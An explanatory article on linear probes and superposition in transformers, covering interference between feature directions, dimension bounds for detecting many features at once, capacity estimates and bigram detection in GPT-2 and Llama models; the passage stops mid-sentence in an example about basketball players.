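# Can linear probes detect more features in a transformer than its hidden states have dimensions?

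## What does it mean to detect more features than dimensions?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. For each token of its input (a word or piece of a word), a transformer holds a fixed-length list of numbers. To find out what these lists contain, researchers often train linear probes, small classifiers that each detect one property, such as whether the last two words were "social security". In GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 numbers. Probes can read more than 768 separate properties from it, even though a space with 768 dimensions has room for at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. The way GPT-2 handles its own vocabulary gives good reason to think so. It is harder to say how many more properties probes can read and whether the model uses them.

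### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and the model uses the result to score every token that might come next. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described how each layer reads the vector at a position through a linear map (a set of weighted sums), computes something from it, and adds the output back in. The vector after any layer is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. This vector is called the *hidden state*, or residual stream, and its number of coordinates is the *hidden dimension*, d.

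The stack alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, and GPT-2 Small has twelve of each. Attention layers move information between positions, so the hidden state at "security" can reflect the "social" before it. MLP layers work on each position separately. They pass the hidden state through a larger set of units called neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function to it.

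An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the hidden state has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions that carry their outputs onward by 100 to 1.

### Linear probes

A *feature*, in the sense that matters here, is a property of the input that may be present or absent at a token position. A linear probe for one feature consists of a weight vector w, with one weight for each coordinate of the hidden state, and a single number b. Given a hidden state h, the probe flags the feature if

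w·h + b > 0,

where w·h stands for w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d. In geometric terms the probe cuts the space of hidden states in two with a flat boundary and flags everything on one side. For GPT-2 Small a probe has 769 adjustable numbers.

To set those numbers, a researcher needs labelled examples. She runs text through the model, saves the hidden states after one chosen layer, and marks each position 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. A short program can do the marking for a feature like "the last two tokens were *social security*". The usual fitting method is logistic regression, which converts the score s = w·h + b into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b step by step to reduce a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from the label. The model does not change during fitting, and a fair test of the probe uses text left out of the fitting.

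Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Researchers often fit many probes at once. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes this as logits = Wh + b, where h is the hidden state, each row of the matrix W is one probe's weight vector, and each logit is one probe's score. W can have more rows than h has dimensions, but that doesn't mean the extra rows can give correct answers.

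Linear probes are restricted to weighted sums for two reasons, even though a more flexible classifier would read more out of the same vectors. First, a flexible probe can do too much of the computation itself. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared linear probes with small neural networks at naming the word behind a hidden state. The networks could extract more, but some of the extra signal seemed to come from memorization by the probe. Second, each transformer layer begins with a linear map, so the next layer could pick up in a single step any feature that a linear probe can read.

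### The vocabulary of GPT-2 Small

Language models typically have more tokens in their vocabulary than dimensions in their hidden states. The configuration in Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation lists 50,257 tokens and a hidden dimension of 768, or about 65 tokens per dimension. At the input, the model represents each token as an embedding of 768 numbers and adds a vector for its position. The embeddings give the tokens 50,257 directions, which cannot all be at right angles to one another in a 768-dimensional space.

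GPT-2 uses the same table of 50,257 token vectors at its output as at its input. To score each candidate for the next token, it rescales the last hidden state and takes the dot product of the result with that token's vector. Each score is a weighted sum of 768 coordinates, as in a linear probe.

The output layer differs slightly from a bank of 50,257 probes because it compares the scores with one another, while a probe compares its score with a fixed threshold. In principle, even this comparison could go wrong with too few dimensions. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) studies tokens that can never receive the top score, whatever the hidden state. In the simplest case, this happens when a token's vector lies inside the shape that the other tokens' vectors enclose. A search of 7 language models and 143 translation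 models found such tokens in 13 of the translation models and none of the language models. The affected tokens were rare and mostly noise. Having too few dimensions does rule out many of the possible rankings. For example, the paper shows that with four tokens and two dimensions, only 12 of the 24 orderings can occur. A model can still work well under this limit if it mostly needs to rank the right candidates near the top.

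Trained probes can also recover tokens from hidden states in later layers. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, whose vocabularies hold about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Some probes were trained to predict the current token and others one of the three tokens before it. At most positions, the probes could easily recover these tokens from the early layers, but at the last token of a name or of a word split into several tokens, accuracy fell sharply within the first few layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", the layers may be overwriting both tokens with a representation of the films. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a related pattern in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. The current token was easiest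 to read in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle, with a partial recovery later. A claim that probes can detect a feature in a model should therefore specify the layer.

Vocabulary is also an easy case in one respect. Each position has exactly one current token, so two token embeddings are never added together there, whereas most other features occur alongside others at the same position.

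### Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

Many researchers assume that a model represents each feature as a direction, and that the hidden state is roughly the sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

h ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m.

Here m is the number of features, a_i is the direction for feature i, and z_i is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not (in some versions z_i can also vary in strength). This is the *linear representation hypothesis*. A feature can still depend on the text in a very complicated way, because only the last step, from features to hidden state, has to be linear.

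If m is larger than d, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so a probe for one feature will pick up a little of the others, an effect known as interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used the name *superposition* for a network representing more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. One network had five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were mostly absent, so that few occurred together, it began to represent additional ones in overlapping directions, and a simple nonlinear function at the output filtered out much of the interference. The demonstration is clean because the experimenters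 made the features themselves, but this also makes it weak evidence about language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

The hypothesis has exceptions. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) mentions a transformer trained on data from a hidden Markov model (a random process whose states the observer cannot see). The transformer represents next-token probabilities in a fractal pattern, and a method that looks only for single directions would miss that structure.

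Besides probes, the usual tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that learns a large set of units and reconstructs each hidden state from the few that are active. It is trained without labels, so researchers have to work out afterward which property of the text, if any, each unit corresponds to.

### Readable, stored and used

Suppose that a thousand probes for a thousand different features all work on the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. It is tempting to conclude that the model has a thousand concepts in superposition and reasons with them. That runs together three claims:

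- The feature is *readable*: a linear probe can flag it accurately in new text.
- The feature is *stored*: it has a direction of its own in the sum that makes up the hidden state.
- The feature is *used*: the model's later computation, and in the end its output, depends on it.

A probe can detect a feature that the model doesn't store as a direction of its own. Suppose a model has seven directions at right angles, one for each day of the week, and represents nothing else about days. Adding up the directions for Monday to Friday and setting the threshold at one half gives a perfect probe for "weekday", although the model has no separate direction for weekdays. "Weekday" is a property of the text that the probe computes from the directions for individual days. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines features as functions of the input text for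 this reason, because they "can exist independently of any language model". The forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* makes the same distinction with an example of a world that contains ten million features and a model of width 10,000 that represents only ten of them. The post also acknowledges that the field has no good definition of "feature", which is one source of the confusion.

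A model may store features that linear probes cannot read. Garg and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into *linear representation*, which means the model stores features as directions, and *linear accessibility*, which means linear probes can read all of them back. They prove that linear accessibility requires more dimensions than linear representation when many features are present at once.

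Reading a feature with a linear probe cannot establish that the model uses it. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about features on six levels and put a successful probe near the bottom. A claim that the model uses a feature ranks higher and requires an intervention, in which researchers remove or alter the feature inside the model and check whether the behavior changes as expected. Rizwan and colleagues likewise caution that their own results "do not by themselves establish a causal mechanism". Shi and colleagues add that a later layer may use a feature without recovering its value accurately, so a poor probe score does not rule out use.

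### Two senses of "bigram"

*Bigrams*, or pairs of adjacent tokens, are convenient features for testing this. Here, a bigram is a feature to detect. At the token "security", for example, the feature "social security" is present if the previous token was "social". The literature on transformers also uses "bigram" for a statistic used in prediction, the probability of each next token given only the current one, such as the high probability of "Obama" after "Barack".

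A very simple model can approximate bigram statistics, which describe how often each token follows another. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a transformer with no layers, which predicts the next token from the current token's embedding alone, does best by approximating them. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) searched larger models for the weights responsible. In models with up to a billion parameters, about 10 million were enough to reproduce the statistics closely when all the others, except those in the embeddings and normalization steps, were set to zero. Most of these 10 million were in MLP layers, especially the first. This result isn't evidence that hidden states record which pair of tokens has just occurred, because predicting from the current token doesn't require information about the previous one. Recognizing "social security" does require it, and the hidden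 state at "security" contains no information about "social" until an attention layer adds it.

Even a small set of tokens forms more ordered pairs than a model has hidden dimensions. 28 tokens form 28 × 28 = 784 ordered pairs, more than the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, and 142 tokens would be enough for a model with 20,000 dimensions. The full vocabulary of GPT-2 gives about 2.5 billion pairs. Many of them would never appear in real text, but ordinary phrases alone provide more than 768. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) used 1,500 phrase bigrams from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, for a single test.

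That test shows how easily a good score on bigrams can mislead. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well MLP neurons could detect the phrases and found a mean AUC of 0.988, where AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. They then looked up the passage that activated each selected neuron most strongly. For almost all of the phrases, the neuron's strongest activation fell on something other than the phrase itself.

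## How can there be more working linear probes than dimensions?

Linear probes cannot recover the exact values of more than d independent features, where independent means that no feature's value is a weighted sum of the others' values. Suppose a researcher runs m probes on many token positions and puts the scores in a table, with one row per position and one column per probe. Apart from the constants b, every column is a weighted sum of the same d columns, which are the coordinates of the hidden states. The table therefore has *rank* at most d, which means that d of its columns determine all the others. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the scores of 768 probes with independent weight vectors determine the score of every other probe. The true values of independent features have no such redundancy, so m probes cannot match the values of m independent features when m is larger than d.

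Shi and colleagues state that when m features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, even the best linear estimates from d dimensions leave at least (m − d)/m of the total variance unexplained. For 10,000 features in 768 dimensions, that is at least 92%.

But a probe's score only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold, which it can do even when it is far from the feature's true value.

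### Presence without exact values

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, two features in one dimension. The hidden state is a single number h, equal to 1 if only feature 1 is present, −1 if only feature 2 is present, and 0 if neither or both are. One probe flags feature 1 when h > 0.5, and another flags feature 2 when −h > 0.5. Both probes are right unless the features occur together, when both miss. If each feature occurs independently at 1% of positions, they occur together at one position in 10,000. Yet however rare the features are, the best linear estimate of either one's value explains only half of its variance, as the bound requires for m = 2 and d = 1.

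The threshold rounds away the errors in the scores, and the rarity of the features keeps those errors from adding up. Thresholds alone would not be enough. In *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023) count the on-off patterns that a set of thresholded outputs can produce. Three probes in a plane can produce only 6 of the 8 possible patterns if their boundaries all pass through the origin, and 7 if the boundaries can shift. By the same formula, 1,000 probes with boundaries through the origin can produce half of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns in 500 dimensions, and the share drops steeply with fewer dimensions. A hidden state with d dimensions cannot support every combination of more than d features, but it may not need to, because most features are absent at any given position.

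### Tokens on a circle

Now place m tokens in two dimensions, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and suppose that each position holds exactly one of them. Token i gets the direction

a_i = (cos(2πi/m), sin(2πi/m)),

and its probe uses the same vector as its weights. The probe's score is then the cosine of the angle between a_i and the hidden state. It is 1 at token i, cos(2π/m) at the two neighboring tokens, and lower everywhere else. Any threshold between cos(2π/m) and 1 cuts token i off from the rest with a straight line. Since this works for every m, two dimensions have room for a million perfect probes. Each token could also win a contest for the top score, unlike the tokens that Grivas and colleagues searched for in 2022.

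However, the gap between the right token's score and its nearest neighbors' scores is only 1 − cos(2π/m), where m is the number of tokens. It is 0.19 for 10 tokens, 0.002 for 100 and 0.00002 for 1,000. With the threshold halfway across the gap, an error of 0.00001 in the score is enough to make a probe for one of 1,000 tokens give the wrong answer. A hidden state in a real model contains much besides the feature a given probe detects, and all of it disturbs the score. The number of probes that work without noise is therefore a poor measure of what a model can hold. The important quantity is the *margin*, the distance between the scores and the threshold when all the vectors have length 1.

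### Several features at once

The circle also works only if each position has one token. If two tokens with opposite directions are present and their directions add, the sum is zero, the same as with no token. Shi and colleagues give the example of three feature directions in a plane at 120° to one another. Each feature is easy to read when it occurs alone, but when all three occur equally strongly they cancel, and no decoder, even a nonlinear one, can distinguish the result from a hidden state with none of them.

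Suppose instead that the model can choose a hidden state for each combination of features, without having to add up fixed directions. Then 2k dimensions are enough for thresholded probes to classify every feature correctly whenever at most k features are present, whatever m is. The argument goes back to Alon, Frankl and Rödl (1985). *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version without thresholds, which needs one more dimension.

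Number the features 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give the probe for feature i the weights (i, i², …, i²ᵏ) and the threshold 1. Its score is

h₁i + h₂i² + … + h₂ₖi²ᵏ,

a polynomial in i whose coefficients are the coordinates of the hidden state. To store a set of features, the model needs a polynomial that is above 1 at those features' numbers and below 1 at all the others. The curve can do this by crossing the level 1 just before and just after each active feature. That makes at most 2k crossings, and a polynomial of degree 2k can cross a level at any 2k points. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the crossing points, one that works is

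1 − (1 − t/r₁)(1 − t/r₂)…,

which is zero at t = 0 and so needs no constant term. The points (t, t², …, t²ᵏ) form the *moment curve*, which gives the argument its usual name.

With one feature at a time (k = 1), the hidden state for feature 10 comes from the polynomial (20t − t²)/99.75, which crosses 1 at t = 9.5 and t = 10.5. Probe 10 scores 1.0025, probes 9 and 11 score 0.9925, and all the others score less. Again, two dimensions are enough for any number of features, but the gap between the top score and the rest is small.

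At least 2k dimensions are also necessary once there are more than 3k features. By this count, GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions, could support any number of probes with up to 384 features present at once, but the margins would be too small to be practical. Bangachev and colleagues show that their version of the construction guarantees a margin of at least about (2m)⁻²ᵏ. For m = 1,000 features and k = 2, this guarantee is around 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, while the 16-bit numbers commonly used to run models have roughly three significant digits.

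Extra dimensions can make the margin large enough to use. If the vectors can be chosen freely, the largest possible margin is about 1/(2√k), or 0.09 for k = 30, however many dimensions there are. Bangachev and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough to get close to this limit. Because that number grows with the logarithm of m, going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it.

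### Medical codes and search engines

The same geometry applies to classifiers that tag clinical notes with codes for diagnoses and procedures. A common kind has one thresholded linear output per code, all computed from the same vector. Grivas and colleagues trained such classifiers on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records with 8,921 codes, and checked whether some input vector could produce the right set of codes for each test note. At 50 dimensions, some sets were impossible, including one with only seven codes. Some were still impossible at 200 dimensions, but above that every set in the test data was possible.

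They then built an output layer that cannot have this problem for up to k codes. It places the codes on a curve with coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, ..., cos kt, sin kt, plus one constant coordinate. For k = 80, the largest number of codes on any note, this takes 161 dimensions. The margin problem also appeared here. As the number of labels grew, the regions of vector space for particular combinations shrank, and some regions for three or more labels became too small for a solver to find at a precision of 10⁻⁸. Adding 16 random dimensions made the regions larger. Grivas and colleagues' final system combined the fixed coordinates with trainable ones and matched the ordinary classifier with up to 50% fewer trainable parameters.

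Search engines often represent each document and each query as a vector and return the documents with the highest dot products. A document then plays the part of a probe, and a query plays the part of a hidden state. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions it takes for every set of k documents to be the top result of some query, with a gap of at least 2γ between the scores of the right documents and the rest. Queries for different sets must then lie at least 2γ apart, and a sphere has room for only so many points at that spacing. For n documents this gives

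d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of size k. With γ = 0.1 and k = 10, the bound is 52 dimensions for a million documents and 81 for a billion.

Weller and colleagues drew a pessimistic conclusion from larger values of k. For a billion documents and k = 1,000, the bound is 6,177 dimensions, more than current embedding models have. But the best possible margin, about 1/(2√k), is only 0.05 at k = 100 and 0.016 at k = 1,000. A margin of 0.1 is impossible at these values of k in any number of dimensions, so the bounds for them don't show that more dimensions would help.

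Weller and colleagues' experiment has a similar weakness. They adjusted the vectors directly by gradient descent, without a language model, so that every pair of documents would be the top result for some query, and they added documents until this failed. The number of documents they could fit grew roughly as the cube of d, which they extrapolated to 1.7 million documents at 768 dimensions, as a best case for any embedding model. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training objective, which treats each query and document as a separate yes-or-no question, much as logistic regression does for a probe. Training then succeeded in close to five dimensions, the theoretical minimum for pairs, almost regardless of the number of documents, so the cubic law came from the training objective. Ordinary training can still fail to find an arrangement that the geometry allows.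 Weller and colleagues also found that leading embedding models did badly on a test with very simple queries about who likes what.

### Interference between random directions

The moment curve allows a separate hidden state for each combination of features. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a hidden state is instead the sum of its features' directions, so a probe has to work despite any overlap between them. We can calculate this overlap for directions chosen at random.

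Let each feature i have a random direction a_i of length 1, and let the probe for feature i use a_i as its weight vector. If k features are present, all at strength 1, the probe's score is

a_i·h = z_i + (sum of a_i·a_j over the other features j that are present),

where z_i is 1 or 0, as before, and the sum is the interference. To find the size of one term, turn the coordinate axes so that a_i points along the first axis. The term is then the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The coordinate itself averages zero, because it is as likely to be negative as positive. A single overlap therefore has variance 1/d. The overlaps are independent, so k of them add up to a variance of k/d and a standard deviation of

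√(k/d).

With d = 768 dimensions and k = 30 features present, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.20. An absent feature scores 0 on average and a present one scores 1, so a threshold of 0.5 is about 2.5 standard deviations from each average. The interference is approximately normal because it is the sum of many small terms, so the probes give false alarms for about 0.6% of absent features and miss about 0.5% of present ones. The miss rate is slightly lower because only the other 29 features interfere with a present one. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would cut false alarms to 0.1% and raise misses to 2%. With d = 4,096 and a threshold of 0.5, the standard deviation falls to 0.086 and the false-alarm rate to about three in a billion.

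| Features present (k) | False-alarm rate, d = 768 | False-alarm rate, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0006% | negligible |
| 30 | 0.6% | 0.0000003% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.07% |
| 300 | 21% | 3% |

This calculation doesn't depend on m, the total number of features. A probe for one feature works equally well whether the model has a thousand others or a million, as long as the same number are present at a time. But a larger m means more false alarms, and a false-alarm rate of 0.6% over many thousands of absent features can seriously reduce precision.

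The calculation also explains how probes can work while leaving 92% of the variance unexplained. If 30 out of 10,000 features are present at a time, each occurs at 0.3% of positions and has a variance of about 0.003. The interference has a variance of 0.039, thirteen times as large. The score is therefore mostly noise as an estimate of the feature's value, but it still falls on the correct side of the threshold more than 99% of the time.

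In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) derives the same variance and tests the bell-curve approximation by simulation. The simulations covered 2 to 24 active features, 512 to 4,096 features in total and 64 to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials for each setting. The predicted failure rates got closer to the observed ones as failures became rare.

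Choosing the directions more carefully would hardly reduce the average interference. Shi and colleagues review a classical result that applies when each probe uses its own feature's direction. For m features in d dimensions, the average squared overlap is then at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). With 50,000 features in 768 dimensions, this minimum is within 2% of the 1/d that random directions give.

A trained model can still do better than this, for two reasons. It can put the unavoidable overlap between pairs of features that rarely occur together, and the probe's weight vector doesn't have to equal the feature's direction. Garg and colleagues illustrate the second reason with overlapping directions for "cat" and "happy". As long as the two directions are not the same, a "cat" probe can be at right angles to the "happy" direction and pick up no interference from it. Fitting a probe on labelled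 data can find weights of this kind for the features that interfere most.

A model can also do worse. Related features often occur together and may have similar directions, and interference from strong features can obscure weak ones. The value of k is uncertain too. Sparse autoencoders don't resolve this, because researchers choose k in advance for many of them. Vompa, for example, set it to 32 in experiments on a language model.

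### Guarantees for every combination

Linear probes usually work when feature directions are random, but they can still fail on some combinations of features. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions probes need to succeed on every combination of at most k of the m features, when the hidden state is a sum of feature directions. They prove that O(k² log m) dimensions are enough, meaning at most a constant times k² log m.

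The proof again uses random directions, this time with each coordinate equal to +1/√d or −1/√d. The chance that two of them overlap by more than some small amount μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs, so some choice of directions keeps every overlap below μ once d is larger than 4 ln m/μ². The interference from k features then stays below kμ even if all of them push the same way. Setting kμ to 0.5, so that a threshold of 0.5 always works, gives

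d = 16k² ln m.

For a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the number of dimensions required grows with k². With 50,000 features, the formula covers two at a time in 768 dimensions and four at a time in 4,096. For k = 30, it requires 156,000 dimensions, more than the 50,000 needed to give every feature its own.

A better proof could not improve much on k². Garg and colleagues show that the number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(m/k), whatever directions and probes are used. To prove this, they make a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the response of probe i to feature j alone, and scale each row so that its diagonal entry is 1. If the probes separated the features perfectly, every other entry would be 0 and the table would have rank m, but its rank is at most d. Noga Alon proved that a low-rank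 table with ones on the diagonal must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal. This also applies to any large enough subset of the features, so every such subset contains an interfering pair. A counting result from graph theory then implies that some probe responds to at least 2k other features by more than 1/k each. At least k of those responses have the same sign, and when those k features occur together, their combined interference is as large as the signal.

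An earlier version of the theorem concerns recovering values to within a small error. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for thresholded probes on features that are either present or absent, provided k is less than √m, so thresholds don't get around it. Applying a non-decreasing function such as a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) to the score doesn't help either, because it never moves a lower score above a higher one.

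Non-linear reading needs far fewer dimensions, only O(k log(m/k)), according to results from 2006 in *compressed sensing*, the study of how to reconstruct mostly-zero signals from few measurements. A linear probe reads one feature at a time and treats all the others as noise. A compressed-sensing decoder estimates all the features together, by searching for the values that reproduce the hidden state exactly and have the smallest total size. Once the decoder has attributed part of the hidden state to "cat", the trace of "cat" in the "happy" score no longer counts as evidence for "happy".

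The number of dimensions required also falls from roughly k² to k if the probes stay linear but the hidden state need not be a plain sum. In this setting, Bangachev and colleagues need only k log m dimensions for a good margin. The k² requirement therefore comes from both adding up fixed directions and reading them linearly for every combination of active features. A network could avoid part of it by adjusting the strengths of the active features so that their interference cancels. In simulations with 1,024 features and 128 dimensions, Vompa computed such adjustments by gradient descent and recovered the active features better than from plain sums. Nobody has shown that language models make such adjustments.

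It is also unsettled whether non-linear reading recovers more from real hidden states. Vompa trained several sparse autoencoders on one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B and measured how much the model's prediction error rose when their reconstructions replaced the hidden states. An ordinary autoencoder, which reads all its features in a single step, raised the error by 0.10. An autoencoder that found features one at a time, subtracting each before looking for the next, raised it by 0.04, but another non-linear method, with 8 or 16 rounds of refinement, raised it by 0.13.

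### Guarantees for most combinations

Requiring success on every combination is a strict test, because there are about 10¹⁰⁸ ways to choose 30 features out of 50,000, and text will never contain more than a tiny fraction of them. Vompa therefore fixes one combination of k features in advance, draws the directions at random, and asks how many dimensions are needed for every score to be accurate with high probability.

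The answer follows from the bell-shaped interference. The chance that the interference on one probe reaches ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/(2k)). Adding up this chance over all m probes and keeping the total below δ gives

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ),

if there is no other noise. For a threshold of 0.5, ε is 0.5 and the requirement is 8k ln(2m/δ), which grows with k where the worst-case formula grows with k². With 50,000 features, 30 of them present and a 1% chance of any error among all the probes, it comes to 3,868 dimensions, just within the width of a model like Llama-2-7b.

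| Dimensions | Features at once, every combination (16k² ln m) | Features at once, a given combination with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2 | 5 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 31 |

Both columns assume 50,000 features and no probe errors. A researcher who can tolerate a 0.6% false-alarm rate can go up to 30 features even in 768 dimensions.

The two guarantees are compatible. If each combination has at most a 1% chance of failing when the directions are drawn at random, then in a typical draw about 1% of combinations or fewer fail. The lower bound by Garg and colleagues shows that some combinations must fail when d is too small, but these can still be a small share of the total.

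For language models, it matters which combinations of features make the probes fail. The 1% refers to combinations picked without regard to the directions, which isn't how text or training works. Training might push the failures onto combinations that never occur in ordinary text. Probes would then do better on ordinary text than the formula suggests, but they could fail on unusual text. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", where a model can't rely on "Christmas" and "December" occurring together. The paper calls the connection between these theorems and the workings of language models speculative. The formula is a good reason to expect thousands of probes to work in a few thousand dimensions, and it shows what the answer depends on, but it can't replace a measurement on a trained model.

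### Estimates of capacity in real models

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tries to estimate how many features actual models have room for by counting *near-orthogonal* directions, meaning directions of which no two overlap by more than some tolerance ε. In a model's token embeddings, most pairs are nearly at right angles, while related tokens such as "cat" and "Cat" have clearly higher overlaps. Guha therefore sets ε at the mean overlap between embeddings plus two standard deviations. For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, this gives 0.0645.

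A standard formula for random vectors, with its constant fitted to simulations, gives only 277 directions at that tolerance, far fewer than the model's 32,000 tokens. Guha concluded that training must pack vectors much more tightly than chance would. Guha then used gradient descent to spread up to 32,000 vectors as far apart as possible in 32 to 4,096 dimensions, and fitted a new formula to the results, which gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B.

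The comparison that motivates the new formula is invalid because it holds random vectors to a stricter standard than the embeddings. The figure of 277 is the number of random vectors for which every pair stays within the tolerance, but many pairs of embeddings exceed it because Guha's ε is only a typical upper value. Measured in the same way as the embeddings, random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a mean overlap of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/64, which makes ε about 0.031. By this measure, Llama's embeddings are less orthogonal than random vectors, so they are not evidence of tight packing.

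The estimate of 40 million has other weaknesses. It extrapolates from 32,000 vectors to more than a thousand times as many, and it depends exponentially on ε. For a model with 8,192 dimensions, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimate from 240 million to 200 trillion. Guha acknowledges this sensitivity, calls the choice of ε a heuristic, and recommends using the numbers to compare models rather than as absolute counts. The method also fails for most models that use one table of token vectors for both input and output, as GPT-2 does, because their embeddings tend to overlap heavily.

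Even an exact count of near-orthogonal directions would not show how many features can be present at once. If overlaps can be as large as 0.0645, those of just eight features can add up to push a probe past a threshold of 0.5. Typical combinations of features interfere less, and near-orthogonality matters less for them. For 40 million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, Vompa's formula still allows 22 features at a time with 99% probability, compared with 31 for 50,000 directions. Having 800 times as many features lowers the number that can be present at once by only nine, so 40 million is not an upper limit. These calculations all assume that the features are already in the hidden state, but a model with a limited number of neurons may not be able to compute that many.

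## Must a model compute a bigram before a probe can detect it?

A linear probe can detect "social security" even if the model has computed nothing about the phrase. The hidden state at "security" only has to hold the previous and current tokens as separate vectors, because the probe can combine them. A successful bigram probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has a feature for that bigram. Models also compute features of particular token pairs, and in principle a layer can compute many more of these features than it has neurons.

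### Detecting a pair by adding two scores

Suppose that the hidden state is an *additive code*,

h = p_x + c_y + (other features),

where p_x is a direction for "the previous token is x" and c_y is a direction for "the current token is y". The two sets of directions have to differ, since otherwise "social security" and "security social" would give the same sum. An attention head can make them differ. It copies the vector for "social" from the previous position and multiplies it by a matrix on the way, which turns it into a new direction. Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, call this operation *binding*, a term from an older field that computes with sums of nearly orthogonal vectors.

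Now take two single-token probes. One scores 1 if the previous token is "social" and 0 if it isn't, and the other does the same for "security" as the current token. Adding their weight vectors gives a single linear probe with a score of

- 2 at "social security",
- 1 at a *hard negative*, which has one of the two tokens but not the other, such as "social media" or "national security",
- 0 everywhere else.

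A threshold of 1.5 picks out the pair.

This works for every pair of readable tokens. If n tokens are readable in both positions, 2n directions, none specific to a pair, are enough for n² pair probes. With 28 tokens, 56 directions give 784 probes. GPT-2 Small's hidden states have 768 dimensions, which leaves room for 56 orthogonal directions, so the model could support more bigram probes than it has dimensions without any superposition. The scores still obey the rank limit, since each of the 784 columns of scores is the sum of two columns from a set of 56.

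In a real hidden state, interference from other features adds noise to the scores. With 30 features present in 768 dimensions, the noise in each single-token score has a standard deviation of 0.20. If the noise in the two scores is independent, the noise in their sum has a standard deviation of 0.20 × √2, or 0.28.

| Position | Average score | Distance from the threshold | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
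| "social security" | 2 | 1.8 standard deviations | 4% missed |
| Hard negative | 1 | 1.8 standard deviations | 4% flagged |
| Random negative | 0 | 5.3 standard deviations | 0.000006% flagged |

In 4,096 dimensions, the error rate for positives and hard negatives would fall from 4% to about 0.002%.

Random negatives make the test too easy. A random position in a text rarely contains either token, so nearly all of these examples score around 0. Even a probe that ignored "social" and only looked for "security" would have an AUC of 0.9998 against them. Random negatives are also too easy for training. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the best threshold is about 1, and half of all hard negatives would score above it.

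Hard negatives show whether a probe reads both tokens, but not whether the model has computed anything about the pair. In this example, a probe on the additive code classifies 96% of them correctly, with an AUC of 0.994.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, such as "prime factors", by comparing neurons' activations on each full phrase with those on pairs that shared only one of its words. They found many individual neurons that separated the two almost perfectly. For "social security", they added up the activations of three neurons in one layer. Each of these neurons also responds to unrelated things, but the sum separated the phrase nearly perfectly from every other combination they observed.

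An additive code would allow the same separation. A neuron's input is a weighted sum of the hidden state, just like a probe's score, and the activation function mostly preserves the order of the scores. But these neurons are better evidence than a probe would be, because their weights come from training the model rather than from fitting the labels. The researchers did, however, pick these neurons from many candidates.

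### What an additive code cannot provide

An additive code lets a probe detect each pair separately, but it doesn't let a probe detect an arbitrary group of pairs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives the example of basketball players. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. For any weighted sum of an additive code,

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan),

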